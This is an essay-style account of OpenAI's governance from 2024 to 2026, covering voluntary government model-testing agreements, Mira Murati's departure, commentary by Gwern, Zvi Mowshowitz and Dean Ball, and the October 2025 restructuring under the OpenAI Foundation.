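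Outsiders caught the lapse because the framework was public and Stein-Perlman could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise. Nobody outside the government and the companies could do the same with the memorandums. In the earlier thread on GPT-4o, a commenter had written that OpenAI might be giving the government more than it published, and that the public had no way of knowing. The commenter suggested that the government announce whether each new model complied with reporting standards, even if the test results stayed private.

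Leading AI companies had a mixed record on an earlier pledge, made in 2023, to give the UK institute access to their models. According to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024, while OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was uncertain whether it had shared any before. Companies can also rewrite their own rules, as OpenAI did when it replaced its framework in April 2025. Stein-Perlman thought the new version was better organised and better on the risks of misaligned models used inside the company. But he wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

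### What became of the agreements

On 12 September 2024, two weeks after the signing, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and said that it had given the American and British institutes early access to a research version. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the full o1 before release. They examined the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, compared them with earlier models, and published their findings in November and December, after each model was on sale. OpenAI had apparently not given testers access to GPT-4o before launch, so the early access it gave them to o1 is the best evidence that the agreements changed what a company did.

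The Trump administration kept the institute its predecessor had created, but in 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". In May 2026 the center renegotiated the terms of the testing agreements and signed up more companies.

That spring, AI companies still made the final decision about whether to release their models. The UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI released a version to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. OpenAI may have been right to trust its safeguards, but Anthropic had made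 the opposite choice with Mythos, a model of similar ability, and held it back.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. This framework was also voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The same article covered a 269-page draft bill from two members of the House of Representatives. It described the bill as the most serious AI safety bill so far, and people working on AI safety were divided over it. By early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. The government had gained the visibility and practice that Mowshowitz hoped for in 2024, and two presidents of different parties had backed voluntary testing, but neither had secured the power to make a company delay a release.

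## Mira Murati's departure and the plan to end non-profit control

On Wednesday 25 September 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released its preview of o1, Mira Murati announced that she was leaving the company after six and a half years. In her note to staff, she thanked Altman and Brockman and praised the company's recent releases. The only reason she gave for leaving was that she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration".

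The same day, Reuters reported a plan to turn OpenAI's core business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit would keep a minority stake but lose control. Altman would receive equity for the first time, and OpenAI would try to remove the cap on investors' returns. The restructured company could be worth $150 billion. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not deny the plan. A spokesperson said the non-profit was core to OpenAI's mission and would continue to exist.

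Later that day Altman told staff that Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI is facing an executive exodus* (2024) quoted him as saying the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". He wrote that Murati had told him only that morning, and that her timing made it sensible to announce all three at once. If so, Altman chose the shared date, and it is weak evidence of a joint protest.

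Sodium, who had posted the news about Schulman, put both Murati's departure and the restructuring in the title of one LessWrong link post. The post quoted the Reuters report and the two executives' notes without suggesting that one event had caused the other. In the press, *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) connected her departure with the company's turn towards profit.

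### Gwern's forecast and the missing notice

A longer exchange took place under *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, Mowshowitz's post about the November 2023 crisis, where readers were still adding news. In March 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had posted *An OA update* there, arguing that Altman had won his fight with the old board. He gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or clearly lose standing by the end of the year, and a 75% chance that Murati would.

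*The New York Times* had just reported that Murati had raised concerns about Altman's behaviour, both with the board and in a memo to him. Gwern thought her internal note responding to the article sounded desperate. OpenAI soon announced that its inquiry had cleared Altman to stay, and Gwern noticed that the announcement flattered Brockman and did not mention Murati. He told investors that a highly competent manager was "looking for exciting new opportunities, even if she doesn't realize it yet".

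Murati's resignation won him a $1,000 bet with an AI researcher. His 75% forecast scores 0.06 by the method used for the forecasts of Brockman's return, far better than a coin toss would. He had also put 85% on Altman still being chief executive in June, 60% on Altman rejoining the board, 85% on the full inquiry report staying private and 25% on Microsoft getting a vote on the board. The first three happened and the fourth did not, so these six forecasts also average 0.06. That is a good record, but most of it depends on his correct judgement that Altman had won.

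A reader asked whether Murati's departure would affect OpenAI's revenue or its ability to build leading models. Gwern did not think it mattered much, calling her "competent but not critical", unlike Sutskever or Brockman. He expected more harm to morale, because her resignation had surprised so many employees and would remind people of the previous year's events. Bloomberg reported that several employees had reacted with a "wtf" emoji on the company's internal chat.

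Another commenter was puzzled by the lack of notice. According to Altman, Murati had explained that she left abruptly because there was never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to go while OpenAI was doing well. The commenter asked why fear of a leak would stop her from telling Altman, who had nothing to gain by leaking the news. The commenter speculated that she was being squeezed out and did not care about making her exit easy for OpenAI, even if the shock upset its funding round and cost her money, or that Altman had known earlier, was misleading his staff about it, and trusted her not to contradict him.

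Gwern replied that the official reason only had to be "a face-saving excuse" for telling Altman at the last possible minute, so it did not have to make sense. He added that the funding round might already have been nearly closed, in which case Murati was risking little. OpenAI announced a week later that it had raised $6.6 billion.

Another, more mundane possibility is that Murati wanted to control her own announcement. With a week's warning, Altman could have made a counter-offer, consulted investors and chosen the date himself. None of these explanations requires a quarrel over the restructuring.

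### The "OA rot" prediction

Gwern also pointed readers to his 23 June comments about what "OA rot" would look like, and said he saw no need to revise them. He argued in *Is OpenAI OK?* that OpenAI had beaten richer rivals around 2020 because a few of its researchers had "taste" and bet on training ever larger models just as this began to work. He said most of them had since left, and those who remained had seen the company threaten people's equity and had reason to keep quiet. He thought OpenAI could keep following the known approach for years while its revenue grew, and then miss the next big idea.

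He thought losing safety researchers would speed this up. Their work had often made models more useful. The most famous example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. He said a company that drove such people out was eating its "seed-corn", even if it released products faster for a while.

The prediction is hard to test because Gwern expected the decline to begin long before outsiders could see it. Good models and rising revenue would be consistent with either a healthy OpenAI or a dying one. He asked whether the company had enough ideas left for a GPT-6, and it had released a model under that name by September 2026. That release and GPT-5.5's results in the British cybersecurity tests are evidence against a decline. More than two years after he wrote, OpenAI looks much more likely to be healthy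 than dying.

### Mowshowitz's reading

Mowshowitz opened that week's roundup by saying that OpenAI and Altman were planning to take their masks off. He had no idea how the plan could be legal, because the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission and nobody had explained how giving up control of the company would serve it. He quoted OpenAI's 2015 statement that it wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and recalled that Altman had told the Senate he held no equity. He also quoted Yudkowsky, who wanted the tax authorities to step in and appoint an impartial board.

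Mowshowitz wrote that Murati's real reason for leaving could be anything, but he found the timing suggestive, along with her brief willingness to replace Altman in November 2023. He described her as the last person at OpenAI who had visibly opposed Altman. He wrote that "at some point the departures add up", and that almost everyone connected with safety or with opposition to Altman had now left.

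He concluded that nobody could rely on an AI company's promises or corporate structure in place of law. The California governor had only days left to decide on SB 1047, and Mowshowitz called the news "the strongest closing argument I can imagine on the need for that bill". The governor vetoed it on 29 September.

Murati's and McGrew's departures are hard to count as losses for safety. In May, Kahn's sources had named both as executives involved in refusing computing power to the Superalignment team. Murati had also publicly sided with Altman before the 2023 crisis was over by sharing the employees' slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people" (Fortune, 2024).

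The restructuring supports Mowshowitz's conclusion much better than the departures do. OpenAI had long cited its non-profit board as a reason to trust the company, and was now planning to remove the board's control. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to have a safety plan regardless of who controlled the company.

Some LessWrong readers were not surprised by the plan. One objected to a different part of the roundup, where Mowshowitz had written that $150 billion was far too low a valuation if OpenAI's equity became genuine. The funding round was reportedly still open, and the reader thought someone who hoped OpenAI would fail to raise the money was making "a big unforced error" by telling investors it was cheap.

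Another reader quoted an older comment by Gwern that undermines the idea that Altman had been wearing a mask. Gwern had pointed out that Altman designed the board's power to dismiss him, giving up control he could have kept. The arrangement put off investors and brought OpenAI more confusion than goodwill, so it made little sense as a trick. Gwern thought Altman had been sincere at first and suffered "giver's remorse" once the company looked likely to make a fortune. This explains why the old directors trusted Altman for so long, which would be hard to understand if he had been pretending since 2015.

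### Dean Ball's reply

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, replied to Mowshowitz on 26 September in *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition*, an issue of his own newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He complained that whenever there was drama at OpenAI, the safety community "cynically seizes the narrative". This time, he argued, it was treating a corporate form that Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI also used as a scandal. He asked whether those companies were less concerned about safety than OpenAI, given that Musk supported SB 1047 and Anthropic had made safety one of its main selling points.

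Ball and most observers he knew had expected a restructuring like this. He thought it might improve OpenAI's governance, because the law on ordinary corporations is more developed and robust than the law on non-profits. He also argued that anyone who feared superintelligent machines had better arguments for SB 1047 than the restructuring and the resignations.

Ball wrote that senior executives leave technology companies all the time and that working at OpenAI was surely a grind. He suggested that its leaders might now see AGI as a problem of engineering, data centres and politics, with the main scientific breakthroughs made or within sight, and that researchers might not want to run a company like that. He presented this as one of many stories that fitted the facts, without claiming it was the true one. One of his readers added that McGrew's farewell note had mentioned the completion of o1,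 a natural stopping point.

Ball conceded that Murati's departure "raises eyebrows" and that the few hours' notice pointed to "some kind of drama". Otherwise, his account of the resignations was better than Mowshowitz's. Nothing known in September 2024 connected McGrew or Zoph with a dispute over safety or the restructuring, and Mowshowitz's long list of earlier departures could not show why either of them left.

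### Corporate form and control

Ball's comparison with Anthropic is weaker, because being a public benefit corporation doesn't determine who chooses a company's directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests with the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so, and those shareholders generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular on LessWrong, called the duty "kind of vague" and pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an honest attempt to implement it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors.

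Under the plan Reuters described, OpenAI would have had Anthropic's legal form but, as far as anyone knew, nothing like its trust. The plan would also have taken control away from a charity that already had it, whereas Anthropic began as a company. The legal form alone does little to hold a company to its purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped its benefit status by May 2024, months before Ball cited the company as an example, and hardly anyone had noticed.

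The non-profit's loss of control was therefore the real issue, but Ball could still question how much that control mattered. The board's attempt to use it against Altman in November 2023 had failed within days. Mowshowitz himself called the board's control "nominal", which made its removal sound less important than it did in the rest of his commentary.

Neither of them discussed one practical advantage of control by a charity, which is that state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI therefore could not easily restructure over the objections of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based. An ordinary company changing its board would not have faced this obstacle.

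### The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan close to what Reuters had reported. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would own shares in it and do charitable work. In May 2025, after discussions with the two attorneys general, the company announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Mowshowitz was wary, and covered the news in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, under the title "OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control".

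OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. As Reuters had reported, the business became a public benefit corporation, the non-profit received a minority stake, and the cap on investors' returns disappeared. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. Contrary to the report, the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, and Altman received no equity in the restructuring.

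The attorneys general also obtained conditions on safety. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a model's release. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than most people expected in September 2024, and stronger than the testing agreements, which gave nobody outside OpenAI the power to halt a release.

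How well it works depends on who holds these powers. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. To overrule the company, the foundation's directors would mostly have had to overrule decisions they had made as company directors, so Mowshowitz's word "nominal" was still partly accurate. Even so, the outcome was clearly better than the one he had feared, largely because public officials had legal authority over the non-profit. That supports his argument that companies need outside constraints, though in this case existing charity law provided them.

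### Murati's reasons and Thinking Machines Lab

Murati has since said more about Altman, notably in her testimony in Musk's lawsuit, than about her resignation. She spoke to Bloomberg in June 2026, and *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (The News International, 2026) called this her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reported that she reflected on Altman's dismissal and argued that AI had too few structural checks.

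Distrust of Altman probably contributed to Murati's decision to leave, as Gwern had expected. But her complaints dated from 2023, and she worked under him for ten months after his return, so they do not explain the timing of her departure. Her concern about structural checks is consistent with an objection to the restructuring, but it is too general to show that she objected.

Murati had said she wanted to explore on her own, and she did so by founding a company. She announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, with Zoph among its co-founders. His joining her raises some doubt about how independent the September resignations were, although she could have recruited him afterwards.

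Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Fortune (2026) reported conflicting accounts of his exit. Murati reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed him over his conduct. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving and that she fired him two days later. Either way, his return makes it unlikely that he left OpenAI in 2024 because he deeply objected to Altman or the restructuring, which supports Ball's caution.

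The lab continued without them and in July 2026 released Inkling, which it described as a model with 975 billion parameters, or weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the lab built Inkling for companies to adapt to their own needs and admitted that it was not the best model available. Gwern's tip to investors has proved to be a good one. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion.
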